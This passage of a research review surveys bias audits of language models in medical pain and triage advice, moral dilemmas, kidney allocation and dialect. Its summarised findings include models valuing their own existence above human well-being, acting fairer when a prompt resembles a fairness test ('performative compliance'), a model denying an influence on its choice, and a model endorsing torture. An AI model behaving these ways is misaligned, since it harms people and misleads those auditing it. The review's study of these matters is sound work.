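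Six differences remained significant under a weaker correction applied within a single configuration. All six favoured Black patients, if a higher pain rating or more opioids counts as favourable, and all six appeared when the prompt stated the patient's race. The largest opioid gap was in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on, which offered an opioid to Black men 10.3 percentage points more often than to white men. Young and Matthews suggest that post-training may teach models to respond carefully to a stated race, but they did not test this. That explanation would fit the hiring audits, in which most recent chat models slightly favoured Black applicants.

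Recommendations differed far more between models than between groups of patients. Llama 3.2 recommended the high dose for white men in 93 percent of its answers and Gemma 3 in 6 percent, a difference of 87 percentage points. The largest gap between two groups of patients on the same measure was 9.7 points. Gemma 3 also recommended the high dose about 25 points more often when run through a commercial service than in a compressed version on the researchers' computer, although the software and prompt format differed too.

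A hospital's choice of model could therefore affect a patient's dose much more than the patient's race would. This is not discrimination by the model, since the hospital uses the same model for every patient. But there could still be a racial gap in doses across a country if hospitals that serve different racial groups bought different models, and an audit of any one model would miss it.

### Triage audits from 2026

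EQUITRIAGE, Young and Matthews's 2026 audit of emergency triage, found much less stable decisions. It reports that swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9 and 43.8 percent of decisions across five proprietary models. The lower figures are within the range of noise floors that Bellibatlu and colleagues measured, but 43.8 percent is well above it. A patient's sex can alter the likely cause of symptoms such as abdominal pain, so some of the changes may be correct, and the flip rate alone can't show how many were mistakes.

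An audit based on patient outcomes can detect triage errors without anyone having to decide in advance whether a label is clinically relevant. If a patient turned out to be seriously ill, a label that moved them down the queue caused a potentially dangerous error. Jarrett, Yun and colleagues (2026) used this method to judge changes in emergency triage. According to Young and Matthews' summary, information about psychiatric history, homelessness, substance use, age and frequent emergency visits caused harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance status did not.

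Labelling patients as homeless slightly raised their assigned urgency in the Mount Sinai preprint but caused harm in the audit by Jarrett and colleagues. These findings are compatible because a label can raise a group's average urgency while lowering it for its sickest members. In a queue, moving one patient forward also pushes others back.

The wording of a note can matter as well as the facts in it. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that stigmatising language shifted a model's decisions towards less aggressive treatment, and that a single sentence of it could have an effect.

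### Why the results differ

The audits' findings on race are more alike than their headlines suggest. Being labelled Black raised urgent triage by less than two points in the Mount Sinai preprint, changed pain ratings by less than a fifth of a point in Young and Matthews' second study, and caused no harmful change in priority in the outcome-based audit. The large or harmful effects came mainly from sexual orientation, gender identity, homelessness and psychiatric history. Young and Matthews tested none of these, so their results are no reason to doubt those effects.

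The measured gap also depends on the comparison patient. Omar and colleagues compared each labelled patient with one who had no label, so their gaps include any effect of adding a label at all. Young and Matthews compared each patient with a white man whose race and sex the prompt stated in the same way, which removes most of that effect.

The questions also differ in how much the symptoms determine the answer. The symptoms largely determined the pain ratings in Young and Matthews' studies, where the case accounted for at least 79 percent of the variation on Q-Pain. For each of the six original cases, Llama 3.2 gave every patient the same rating. Whether a patient with back pain needs a mental-health assessment depends much less on the symptoms, so a label can have more influence.

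The models may have improved too. Omar and colleagues ran their preprint's tests in 2024, and Young and Matthews collected their answers in November 2026. When Logé and colleagues introduced Q-Pain in 2021, they found significant differences in how GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated groups defined by race and gender. Young and Matthews found almost none in newer models on the same cases, though they used different prompts. Another team had already found that race and sex had no effect on GPT-4's and Gemini's pain ratings or opioid recommendations in 40 real cases.

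However, newer models are not consistently better, since the high EQUITRIAGE flip rates are also from 2026. Results on pain can also vary between models. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that Qwen suggested women needed less pain medication. Young and Matthews tested several Qwen models in English and found no such gap that remained after correction.

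## Moral dilemmas in which only the people's identity changes

In medicine, a patient's symptoms or later health can show whether a model was right to treat two people differently. A moral dilemma usually offers no such check. If a model would sacrifice a man but not a woman, swapping the victim reveals the difference, but it takes a moral argument to decide whether either answer is correct. Researchers have asked models three kinds of question:

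- **Who should be saved?** The model chooses between two groups of people in danger.
- **Is an act acceptable?** The model judges the same act with a different victim or a different person committing it.
- **Who deserves a scarce good?** The model decides who gets a kidney, for example, or charitable aid.

Most of these experiments state the people's characteristics outright, though some make the model deduce them from a puzzle.

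### Early tests of Delphi and GPT-4

Delphi was a research system that returned short moral verdicts, such as "It's okay" for skipping work when you are sick. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes a test of 8,094 combinations, pairing 38 human rights with 213 identities from 12 groups. Delphi agreed with every right for all the genders and sexual orientations. Some statements were about the world as it is and others about the world as it should be, so a "no" to the claim that homeless people have some right might describe how society treats them without endorsing it.

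A model can endorse statements of everyone's rights in the abstract and still judge people differently when something else is at stake. Fulgu and Capraro (2024), in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, asked GPT-4 whether it was acceptable to harass a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. On a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"), it answered 1 in all 50 runs. Its average answer was 3.34 for harassing a man and 3.61 for sacrificing one person of unstated gender, so it rated harassing a woman as less acceptable than sacrificing someone's life.

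Abuse produced a similar gap, with averages of 1 for a woman and 4.2 for a man. For torture, the averages were 4.25 and 4.74, and the difference was not significant. Fulgu and Capraro argue that a general protectiveness towards women would have affected the torture results too. They suspect that post-training made GPT-4 especially sensitive to harassment and abuse because these are central to debates about gender equality, but they did not test a version without post-training.

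When the researchers asked GPT-4 to rank all these wrongs in one list, it made no distinction by gender in any of 20 runs. The list put the man and the woman side by side, which made the contrast obvious. GPT-4 could evidently state an equal standard but didn't apply it when judging one case at a time.

In another test, Fulgu and Capraro varied the person committing the violence as well as the victim. In the scenario, a bomb expert can disarm a nuclear device only by violently inducing extreme stress in an innocent bystander. They report two of the averages below, and the other two follow from the differences they give.

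| Bomb expert | Violence against Adam | Violence against Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew | 3.85 | 1.75 |
| Amanda | 6.40 | 3.10 |

GPT-4 was more permissive when the victim was a man and when the expert was a woman, but these results all come from a single story.

### Violence for a greater good in newer models

In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) asked ten newer models the questions about abuse and torture, 50 times each. The table also includes GPT-4's earlier ratings for comparison.

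| Model | Abuse a woman | Abuse a man | Torture a woman | Torture a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 4.20 | 4.25 | 4.74 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 5.08 | 6.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.48 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.04 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 5.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.87 | 7.00 | 6.74 | 7.00 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.32 | 7.00 | 6.94 | 6.98 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 4.12 | 4.78 | 4.84 | 6.20 |
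| Claude Fable 5 | 4.79 | 5.06 | 5.00 | 5.10 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |

Six of the ten newer models rated abusing a man as significantly more acceptable than abusing a woman. Across all ten, the average gap was 2.13 points for abuse and 0.78 for torture, which fits the idea that the models respond to the particular kind of violence. But GPT-5.5's gap was nearly as large for torture as for abuse, and Mistral's was significant only for torture.

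Llama, Copilot and DeepSeek showed no gap between identities, but Llama and Copilot rejected every act while DeepSeek fully endorsed every one. All three would pass a substitution audit, even though DeepSeek strongly agreed with torture regardless of who the victim was.

Refusals hid part of the gap. Gemini and Claude Fable 5 sometimes declined to answer, but only when the victim was a woman. Claude Fable 5 refused 16 of the 50 questions about abusing a woman, and Bolzoni and Capraro left these refusals out of the model's average. If each refusal counted as "strongly disagree", that average would fall from 4.79 to about 3.6, and the gap between abusing a woman and abusing a man would grow from 0.27 to about 1.5 points.

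All these figures depend on one wording and one threat. Havinga (2026) varied both in *When the Top Answer Decides*, which tested Jev and five other decision models. The models rated insulting, harassing, abusing and torturing a man or a woman in ten wordings, with the scale running in both directions. The act was meant to stop a nuclear apocalypse, a pandemic or a bomb, or to save hostages or a kidnapped child.

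In all 120 combinations of six models, four acts and five threats, the average rating was higher when the victim was a man. The smallest gap was 0.03 points. Under the threat of an apocalypse, Perplexity's model had a gap of 2.76 points for harassment, larger than GPT-4's 2.34. With no threat to avert, the gaps for harassment, abuse and torture were close to zero. The result for the bomb expert story did not replicate well. The difference between Amanda harming Adam and Andrew harming Anna was at most 0.88 points, compared with 4.65 for GPT-4.

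Havinga also gave the six models the everyday yes-or-no decisions that Tamkin and colleagues had written. Five of them showed a statistically significant preference for women over men, but the difference in the average probability of "yes" was no more than 1.5 percentage points. So a model with a large gap between women and men in an apocalyptic dilemma may show only a slight one in decisions about loans or visas.

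The gap in the violence ratings also appeared in the three underlying models that Havinga tested, so training for the decision format did not create it. Human writing could have contributed to it. In a 2016 study by FeldmanHall and colleagues, people were more willing to sacrifice a man than a woman, an effect known as moral chivalry. Bolzoni and Capraro suggest that models may amplify this effect, but their data cannot confirm that.

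### The same claim about fairness in 27 versions

*Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo, 2026) uses 550 sentences from ETHICS, a collection of moral examples labelled by people. For example, "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard" counts as fair, while a child's claim to deserve a pet for being irresponsible counts as unfair. Each sentence appeared in 27 versions that changed the pronoun, grammatical number or name, or added a phrase such as "as a woman". Nine models classified all 14,850 resulting sentences as fair or unfair.

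Every model judged women's claims fair more often than men's, by 2.4 to 14.0 percentage points. Most models were even more lenient towards non-binary people. GPT-4o Mini, for example, judged their claims fair 9.8 points more often than men's and 5.2 points more often than women's. Fernandes and colleagues report the same gaps, 29.5 and 19.0 points, for both Grok 4 and LLaMA 8B, an unlikely coincidence that suggests a reporting error.

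The sentences come with labels, so it is possible to check whether the leniency was a mistake. GPT-4o Mini agreed with the labels 4.4 points more often for men, and 4.6 points more often for women, than for non-binary people, so the extra leniency included more errors.

Part of the non-binary effect may come from the added words. The non-binary version reads "They, a non-binary person, deserve a raise", while the male version indicates gender with just "He" or "Ethan". As with the unusual labels in emergency notes, a fair comparison would label the man too. Fernandes and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that texts about non-binary people often discuss equality and inclusion, but they did not test it.

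Some grammatical changes affected the judgements even more than gender did. LLaMA 3B called third-person sentences fair 36.3 percentage points more often than sentences addressed to "you". An auditor who compared "you, a man" with "she" would mistake much of that difference for an effect of gender.

### Exchange rates between lives

Questions about who should be saved can also vary the number of people, to measure how many lives in one group a model treats as equal to one life in another. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) call this number an exchange rate in *Utility Engineering*. They show a model two outcomes, ask which it would prefer and allow only "A" or "B" as an answer. They present each pair in both orders and record how often the model chooses each outcome.

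They then look for utilities, numbers that measure how strongly the model favours each outcome, that best fit all the choices. To allow for inconsistent answers, each utility follows a bell curve with average μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

Suppose a model saves one Green over one Blue in 69 percent of trials, and every outcome has a variance of 0.5, so the bottom of the fraction is 1. Because Φ(0.5) is about 0.69, saving the Green has a utility about 0.5 higher than saving the Blue. The exchange rate is the number of Blues whose rescue has the same utility as saving one Green. If doubling the number of people saved always adds 0.5 to the utility, that number is two.

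But suppose that doubling the number adds only 0.1. It then takes five doublings, or 32 Blues, to balance one Green. The model's preference between one Green and one Blue is the same as before, but it responds less to numbers. It would save two Blues over one Blue in 54 percent of trials, compared with 69 percent in the first case. An extreme exchange rate can therefore come from a weak response to numbers as well as from a strong preference between groups.

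| One Green chosen over one Blue | Difference in utility | Blues per Green if doubling adds 0.5 | Blues per Green if doubling adds 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 0.1 | 1.15 | 2 |
| 69% | 0.5 | 2 | 32 |
| 84% | 1.0 | 4 | 1,024 |

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense, including some that put the model's own existence above human well-being. They base this on how consistent the models' choices are with one another. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. Larger models were also more decisive and more consistent across variations of the same comparison.

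#### Forced choices and option order

One objection to these dilemmas is that they don't let a model answer that two lives are equal, and a forced choice can magnify a slight leaning, as in hiring. When Havinga asked Cloudflare's model to guess the gender of a child who had written a phrase with no gender cue, it answered "girl" 85 percent of the time. When "can't tell" was available, it chose that for every phrase, as did three of the other five models. That question was about an unknown fact, however, and a model might respond differently to a moral choice.

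Models can also favour an option because of its position. Mazeika and colleagues offset this by presenting the options in both orders and combining the results, so that if a model always answers "A", each group is chosen half the time. But a model that compares the groups carefully and has no preference would produce the same result as one that always answers "A" and may not have compared them at all. Reporting the results for each order separately would distinguish the two cases.

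#### One added sentence

The wording around the choice also matters. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) used a question much like the one in *Utility Engineering*. Models from five families chose which of two groups to save from death, with one to ten people in each group. The groups differed in gender, age, wealth, handedness or nationality (American or Nigerian). The researchers ran every comparison eight times, four in each order.

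The researchers then added text that favoured one group, such as "I personally would prefer to save" followed by the group's name, and ran a matching version that favoured the other group. Most additions were a single sentence, but one kind consisted of three sample answers that chose the favoured group even though it was smaller.

On average, an addition changed how often the model chose a group by 15.0 percentage points, while repeating the original question changed it by only 1.1 points. In the invented example, a 15-point shift up or down from 69 percent would move the exchange rate from two Blues per Green to either 1.15 or four. For the model that barely responds to numbers, the same shift would move the rate from 32 to either two or 1,024. Coherent choices under one wording therefore don't guarantee a similar exchange rate under another.

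In 17.7 percent of the cases where an addition had a statistically significant effect, the effect was the opposite of the one intended. For example, DeepSeek by default saved six old people over five young ones. It chose the young in five of eight runs with an addition meant to favour them, and in six of eight with one meant to favour the old.

Many of the reversals came from GPT-5.2 with its reasoning mode off, and they made up 75 percent of that configuration's significant effects on this task. When other configurations produced reversals, their written reasoning often mentioned discrimination or fairness, as if the model were correcting for an unfair request. But a model's explanation may not show what caused its choice. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 about its reversals, it usually identified the added sentence but denied that the sentence had made any difference.

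These reversals make it harder to fix a bias with an instruction. When a model already favoured one group, pushing it towards the other backfired in 26.1 percent of significant cases, twice as often as pushing it further towards the group it favoured. In 44.4 percent of the tests where a model had shown no clear preference on the plain question, it still responded significantly more to a push towards one group than to the matching push towards the other.

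Blandfort and colleagues say their results are evidence about forced choices, not a direct measurement of a model's values. The same reading is safer for exchange rates. They predict what a model will choose when asked the same question in the same form, which could still matter if a hospital or relief agency used similar wording.

### Who gets the kidney

Organ allocation is a more realistic version of the same kind of choice. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2026), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues compared language models with people who had faced the same choices in earlier studies. Each question described two patients who needed the only available kidney. They differed in age, alcohol use, number of dependents or health, but the experiment did not vary race or gender.

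When patients differed in only one respect, most models agreed with most people that the younger patient or the lighter drinker should get the kidney. They did not agree about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer. When several characteristics conflicted, people tended to put age before drinking, while many models put drinking first. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker.

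The models were also far more uniform than people. Across 14 questions, people chose the less popular patient 17.3 percent of the time, while the models did so 0.2 to 6.2 percent of the time. Sampling one model repeatedly differs from asking many people, but Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison because a hospital might use one model for every case. A patient whom most people would narrowly reject would have some chance with a varied group of people deciding, but almost none with such a model.

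The models rarely chose to flip a coin when given the option, and rewording it as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" did not make them much more hesitant. Adding an abstention option therefore does not fully answer the objection about forced choice, since a model may not use it even where people are torn.

The researchers then trained four models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. After training, the best model, Qwen-3-14B, correctly predicted 76.7 percent of people's further choices, up from 58.0 percent. When the trained models had the option to flip a coin, they did so more often than before, but usually in cases where the person had made a firm choice.

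### What should stay the same

Agreement with human respondents is a questionable goal for such training. If people are more willing to sacrifice men than women, a model that copies them will be too. Havinga holds that a person's gender should not affect whether harming them is acceptable, whatever most people think. He acknowledges that this is a moral claim, which the data cannot settle. The respondents in the kidney studies were also mostly from Western, educated and wealthy societies, and people elsewhere might have chosen differently.

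Somebody could reject Havinga's position without thinking men's suffering matters less, because "abuse" may suggest domestic or sexual violence when the victim is a woman and something less specific when the victim is a man. If so, changing one word changes the act the reader imagines, much as a smile meant something different on a male Hillary Clinton. An auditor could test this by describing the same injuries in both versions. This explanation would be a weak defence of GPT-5.5, whose ratings also differed by more than four points for torture.

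It is more reasonable for other characteristics to affect the choice. Most people would save five strangers over one, so a model that ignored numbers would be making a mistake, even if it treated every group alike. Age is more contested, and people who agree that race and handedness are irrelevant can still disagree about it. Someone who wants to save the most years of life might choose five young people over six old ones, while someone who counts every life equally would choose the six.

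In the kidney cases, a patient's age might matter because a younger person could live longer with the organ. Favoring patients with dependents would help the children who rely on them, but it would also make a childless person's life count for less. An auditor has to decide which of these reasons to accept before calling a difference in treatment a bias.

For race, a strict standard would require a one-to-one exchange rate and a clear preference for saving more people. The second requirement matters because a model that chose at random would also show no preference between races.

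## Experiments that change how identity is signalled

Most of the moral dilemmas stated people's groups outright, while many hiring audits used only names. Auditors probably can't treat these cues as interchangeable, because the racial gaps in Claude 2.0's decisions shrank when names replaced labels. Other researchers have tested this directly by keeping the group the same and changing the cue.

### Dialect without a label

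Sociolinguists use the matched guise technique to study attitudes to dialect. People hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted the technique to test twelve language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans, and translated each into Standard American English. One version might begin "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and the other "I am so happy". No prompt mentioned race. They also used a second set of tweets, in which those in one dialect were unrelated in meaning to those in the other, because people who speak differently often write about different things too.

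The researchers asked each model to complete a sentence about what a person who says such things tends to be like, and compared the probabilities it assigned to various adjectives. GPT-4 associated African American English most strongly with "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When they asked it about African Americans directly, the top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". The associations with the dialect were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded in a series of American surveys going back to 1933.

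Hofmann and colleagues then had the models match the writers to occupations. The jobs linked most closely to African American English, such as cook, soldier and guard, tended to have less prestige. Those linked least closely to it, such as professor and economist, mostly required a degree. In an imaginary trial where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models chose conviction over acquittal in 68.7 percent of cases for African American English and 62.1 percent for Standard American English. When the defendant had committed murder and the models had to choose between life in prison and death, they chose death in 27.7 percent of cases for African American English and 22.8 percent for Standard American English.

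These rates combine the translated tweets with the unrelated ones, so differences in topic could explain part of the gap, although the researchers report consistent results for both sets. The trials also differ greatly from any real use of a model, because a tweet is not evidence of an unspecified crime and the models could not answer that they had too little information.

Post-training seemed to improve only the stated attitudes. On a scale from −2 to 2, the adjectives that GPT-3 associated with African Americans averaged −0.22, while those of GPT-3.5, which was trained on human feedback, averaged 1.05. The average for the dialect barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that feedback teaches models to conceal their racism. A simpler explanation is that the people giving feedback corrected answers about race and had no reason to look at dialect.

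Tests on newer models still find a penalty for the dialect. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate the same 2,019 pairs on twelve traits. All three rated the African American English versions as less articulate, by about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations of the paired differences. The gap for determination was negligible. The gaps generally grew when both versions were in the same prompt.

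Naming the dialect in the prompt did not reliably narrow the gaps. It made them somewhat smaller for Llama and DeepSeek when the models rated one tweet at a time, but larger for DeepSeek and the GPT-4 model when they were given both versions. Kondapally and colleagues say this contradicts Hofmann and colleagues, but the two studies tested different things. Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans without showing any dialect, whereas Kondapally and colleagues added a label to text that was still in the dialect.

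In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) extend the method to judgements about housing. They compare Standard American English with African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, and report bias related to both race and the prestige of the variety. Comparing the two Nigerian varieties helps to separate these effects, because both suggest a Black African speaker but they differ in prestige. Neither of these newer studies repeats the job or sentencing tests, so they can't show whether those gaps have narrowed.

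### Four cues for the same user

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared dialect with three other cues, using 14.8 million prompts. In the prompts, imaginary users asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether an employer was breaking the law. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender. Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2 answered with yes, no or a dollar figure.

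The researchers signalled a Black or white user in four ways:

- **A name.** A line before the question gave the user's name, such as Tyrone. The names came from three lists, with 100 Black and 100 white names on each.
- **A label.** The same kind of line stated that the user was, for example, a Black male.
- **A conversation history.** Before the question came an earlier exchange between a chatbot and a real person from the group, which might be about converting a Cadillac to electric power.
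- **A dialect.** A language model translated the question into African American English, and a native speaker reviewed the translations. The untranslated question stood in for a white user.

#### What the correlations measure

For each question, Tonneau and colleagues subtracted the model's average answer without a cue from its average answer with one. They then correlated these changes across questions for two cues, to check whether both cues changed the answers in the same way. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of changes rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

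| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Two lists of names for the same race | 0.99 |
| Two collections of conversations for the same race | 0.92 |
| Names and labels for the same race | 0.84 |
| Conversation history and other cues for the same race | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other cues for the same race | 0.49 |
| Black and white versions of the same cue | 0.98 |

The last row is the most surprising. Black and white names changed the answers in almost the same way, and their effects were much more like each other than like those of a conversation history or a change of dialect. Most of a cue's effect on the answers therefore did not depend on the race it signalled. For example, adding any name to a prompt may change the answers.

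The 0.98 correlation doesn't show that the models treated the groups equally. Suppose white names raise the recommended salary for three jobs by $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000, and Black names raise it by $1,000, $3,000 and $5,000. The correlation is exactly 1, yet the recommended salary is $1,000 lower for Black names in every job. A constant difference doesn't affect a correlation, but it is what an auditor usually looks for.

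Random variation may also explain part of the pattern. The average for Black names on one list covers 100 names, while the dialect result for each question comes from a single translation. The dialect results are therefore noisier and would correlate less with any other result. Most comparisons also include the answer without a cue on both sides, which raises the correlations. The difference between 0.99 and 0.49 therefore probably exaggerates how differently names and dialect work.

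#### Gaps that change direction

Tonneau and colleagues measured bias by comparing average outcomes for Black and white users in each of the nine combinations of model and task. In eight of the nine, at least two cues gave gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, for example, Black users appeared to get more positive answers than white users with some cues and fewer with others. The count was also eight of nine for gender.

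The gap measured with a single cue went in a different direction from the gap found with most cues 32.4 percent of the time for race and 22.6 percent for gender. This happened most often with dialect and conversation history, and rarely with names. The majority result isn't necessarily right, though. If a system's users write in African American English and never give their names, the dialect result is the relevant one even when every other cue shows a gap in the other direction.

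An audit that uses one cue can support a claim about that cue in that task, but not a general claim that the model favours or disfavours Black people. This limit applies to the results for Gao and colleagues' fourteen chat models, which were given only names, and for Wang and colleagues' post-trained models, which were given only labels. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues that real users would give and reporting the result for each, because an average could hide gaps in opposite directions.

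#### Why the cues disagree

Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess each user's race, with "unknown" as an option. Llama and GPT-5.2 identified Black users more than 99 percent of the time from a label, but from dialect Llama guessed "Black" only 14.5 percent of the time and GPT-5.2 only 9.7 percent. From names, the models guessed "Black" 4.7 to 35.6 percent of the time, depending on the model and the list of names. From conversation histories, they did so less than 2 percent of the time, so finding no racial gap with that cue would be weak evidence of equal treatment.

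But a cue can also change a model's decisions without the model guessing the user's race. OLMo never guessed "Black" from the dialect, yet its answers differed more between dialects than the other two models' answers did. Translating a question into African American English also made it score as easier to read, while a conversation history made it score as harder to read, and readability predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task. So OLMo may have been responding to the form of the sentences rather than to race, though a Black user who wrote in the dialect would get the different answer in either case.

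### Labels replaced by puzzles

In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) tried to change only how visible a person's group is, whereas changing a name or dialect alters other things too. They adapted 100 everyday dilemmas, each with two options, and had three people mark which option was better for one person in the story. Fourteen models first chose an option without being told anyone's identity. The researchers then listed the gender and race of four people, A to D, and asked the models what to do if each in turn were the person in the story. In the last version, the models had to deduce the same identities from a logic puzzle with clues such as "A is not a woman" and "A and C have the same race".

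The main measure was how often a model switched away from the option that was better for a person after receiving information about their identity. Across thirteen models (the fourteenth mostly gave unusable answers), this happened in 10.3 percent of the possible cases with labels and 14.7 percent with puzzles, a rise of 4.4 percentage points. Switches in the person's favour rose by only 0.9 points.

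Shafiei and colleagues call this "performative compliance". On their account, post-training makes models behave fairly when a prompt looks like a fairness test, and an explicit label makes it look like one. Without the label, the model is less careful even though it can infer the same facts.

#### Who lost from the puzzle

If labels were suppressing prejudice, removing them should hurt some groups more than others. Shafiei and colleagues give each group a net score, the rate of switches in its favour minus the rate of switches against it. Replacing labels with puzzles mainly made the models harsher towards everybody. It lowered the net score by 3.7 points for women and 3.2 for men, and by 3.3 for Black people and 2.9 for white people. Hispanic people lost more, about 5 points, but otherwise the gaps between groups barely changed.

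The most consistent result by group was for women, whose net score fell in 11 of the 13 models (p = 0.022). This result is not statistically significant after Holm's correction for testing eight groups, which requires a p-value below about 0.006.

#### Whether the puzzle itself changes the decision

The rival explanation is that working through a logic puzzle changes how a model decides, whatever the puzzle is about. Shafiei and colleagues show that the models nearly always solved the puzzles correctly, so confusion about who was who does not explain the shift. But a model that solves a puzzle still reasons more before deciding than one that reads a label.

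To test this, the researchers gave six models puzzles of the same form about people's favourite numbers and letters, and used first names to signal race and gender. The table gives each model's average net score. A lower score means more switches against the person.

| Model | Labels | Puzzle about identity | Names and an unrelated puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 6.3 | −1.4 | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.0 | −2.2 | −1.4 |
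| Qwen3 VL 8B | −5.0 | −16.0 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −4.8 | −10.2 | −5.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.4 | 8.2 | 10.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7.6 | 1.5 | 10.1 |

In the three small models at the top, the unrelated puzzle reproduced 85 to 100 percent of the shift. Shafiei and colleagues accept that reasoning explains most of the effect in those models. In DeepSeek and Gemini, the puzzle reproduced only 19 and 33 percent, and the researchers attribute the rest to the missing label.

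That inference is flawed because the version with names has no label either. If a missing label were enough to make these models less careful, the names and the unrelated puzzle should have produced the full shift. The results for DeepSeek and Gemini therefore count against a general effect of solving puzzles, but they don't support performative compliance.

The results with names and no puzzle are even harder to explain. Gemini's score fell to −17.5, far below its score with any puzzle, and adding an unrelated puzzle brought it back to 10.4. Across the thirteen models, names lowered the score in eight and raised it in five, close to what chance would produce. Shafiei and colleagues also considered the prediction that models with more safety training would show larger drops, since their scores could fall further once the label was removed, but the drops in those models were slightly smaller.

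A cleaner experiment would keep the labels and add the unrelated puzzle. If the models again became harsher, the puzzle would be the cause, because the person's identity would not be hidden. The first decision, made without identity information, would also need a version with a puzzle. Without such a test, the study shows that models can decide differently when they have to deduce who someone is, but not that they were only pretending to be fair.

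### Names that signal status

In the study of Chilean surnames, Gemini 3.6 Flash rated people with elite surnames as 62.1 percentage points more likely to come from a high-status background than people with common surnames. When allowed to decline, it guessed the background of everyone with an elite surname and of nobody else. Yet its scores for otherwise identical applicants with elite and common surnames differed by only 0.01 points. Across the eight models, the strength of the association between surnames and status had a correlation of only 0.20 with the gap in decisions, although eight models are too few for a precise estimate.

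Abdullah X also scored applications with no name. Compared with these, Qwen 3.7 Max scored applications with an elite surname 2.7 points lower, those with a common surname 3.3 points lower, and those with a rare surname 5.8 points lower. An auditor who compared elite surnames only with nameless applications would have reported a bias against the elite, even though the model scored all three surname groups lower.

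These results may not apply to American names that signal both race and class. The applications gave explicit evidence on four criteria, which left little room for a surname to affect the results. The author also did not run the planned repeat tests or the English version. A control group of rare names, like this study's, would still be useful in American audits, because Wilson and Caliskan's results depended on how common the names were.

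### Identity in an anonymised résumé

Removing names and pronouns from an application still leaves clues to the applicant's group, as Gaebler and colleagues found with their Texas applications. Dialect can be one of those clues. Hofmann and colleagues separately tested eight features of African American English, including leaving out "is" or "are" and writing "-in" for "-ing", and found that each one strengthened the models' stereotypes. An interview transcript could easily contain several of these features. Hofmann and colleagues also tested whether the results came from a general bias against all dialects or against all departures from standard English, and found that neither could adequately explain them.

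OLMo's answers changed with the user's dialect even though it never predicted that the user was Black. So if a model can't identify an applicant's race when asked, that doesn't show the file is anonymous.

Testing decisions for dialect bias is fairly simple. The auditor rewrites the answers in the anonymised transcripts in Standard American English and compares the two versions' scores. To separate the effects of race from those of informality, the auditor could add a third version with slang or spelling mistakes that don't suggest any racial group.

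### Which proxies a swap can reach

The same approach works for any proxy that an auditor can change without changing the person's qualifications. A hiring auditor could replace a postcode with another at the same distance from the workplace, or a hobby with one that takes as much skill. Kline and colleagues did something similar when they compared an LGBTQ club with other clubs. A college is harder to change fairly, because it can signal both race and the quality of someone's education.

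Each of these swaps measures the effect of one feature, but the effect on a group also depends on how many of its members have that feature. Suppose an audit finds that the same interview transcript scores two points lower in African American English than in Standard American English. If 30 percent of Black applicants and 5 percent of other applicants speak African American English in interviews, the dialect penalty adds 2 × (0.30 − 0.05), or half a point, to the average gap between the groups. Calculating this requires data on how real applicants speak, in addition to the swap results.

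Swaps work much less well for proxies that are also credentials, such as a diploma or an unbroken work history. An auditor can add a two-year gap to a résumé and measure how much the score falls, but the two versions describe people with different amounts of experience. The fall shows that the model penalises gaps, which might be discriminatory or a reasonable response to less experience. To tell which, the auditor needs evidence on whether people with such gaps do the job worse.

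## Experiments that change how the question is asked

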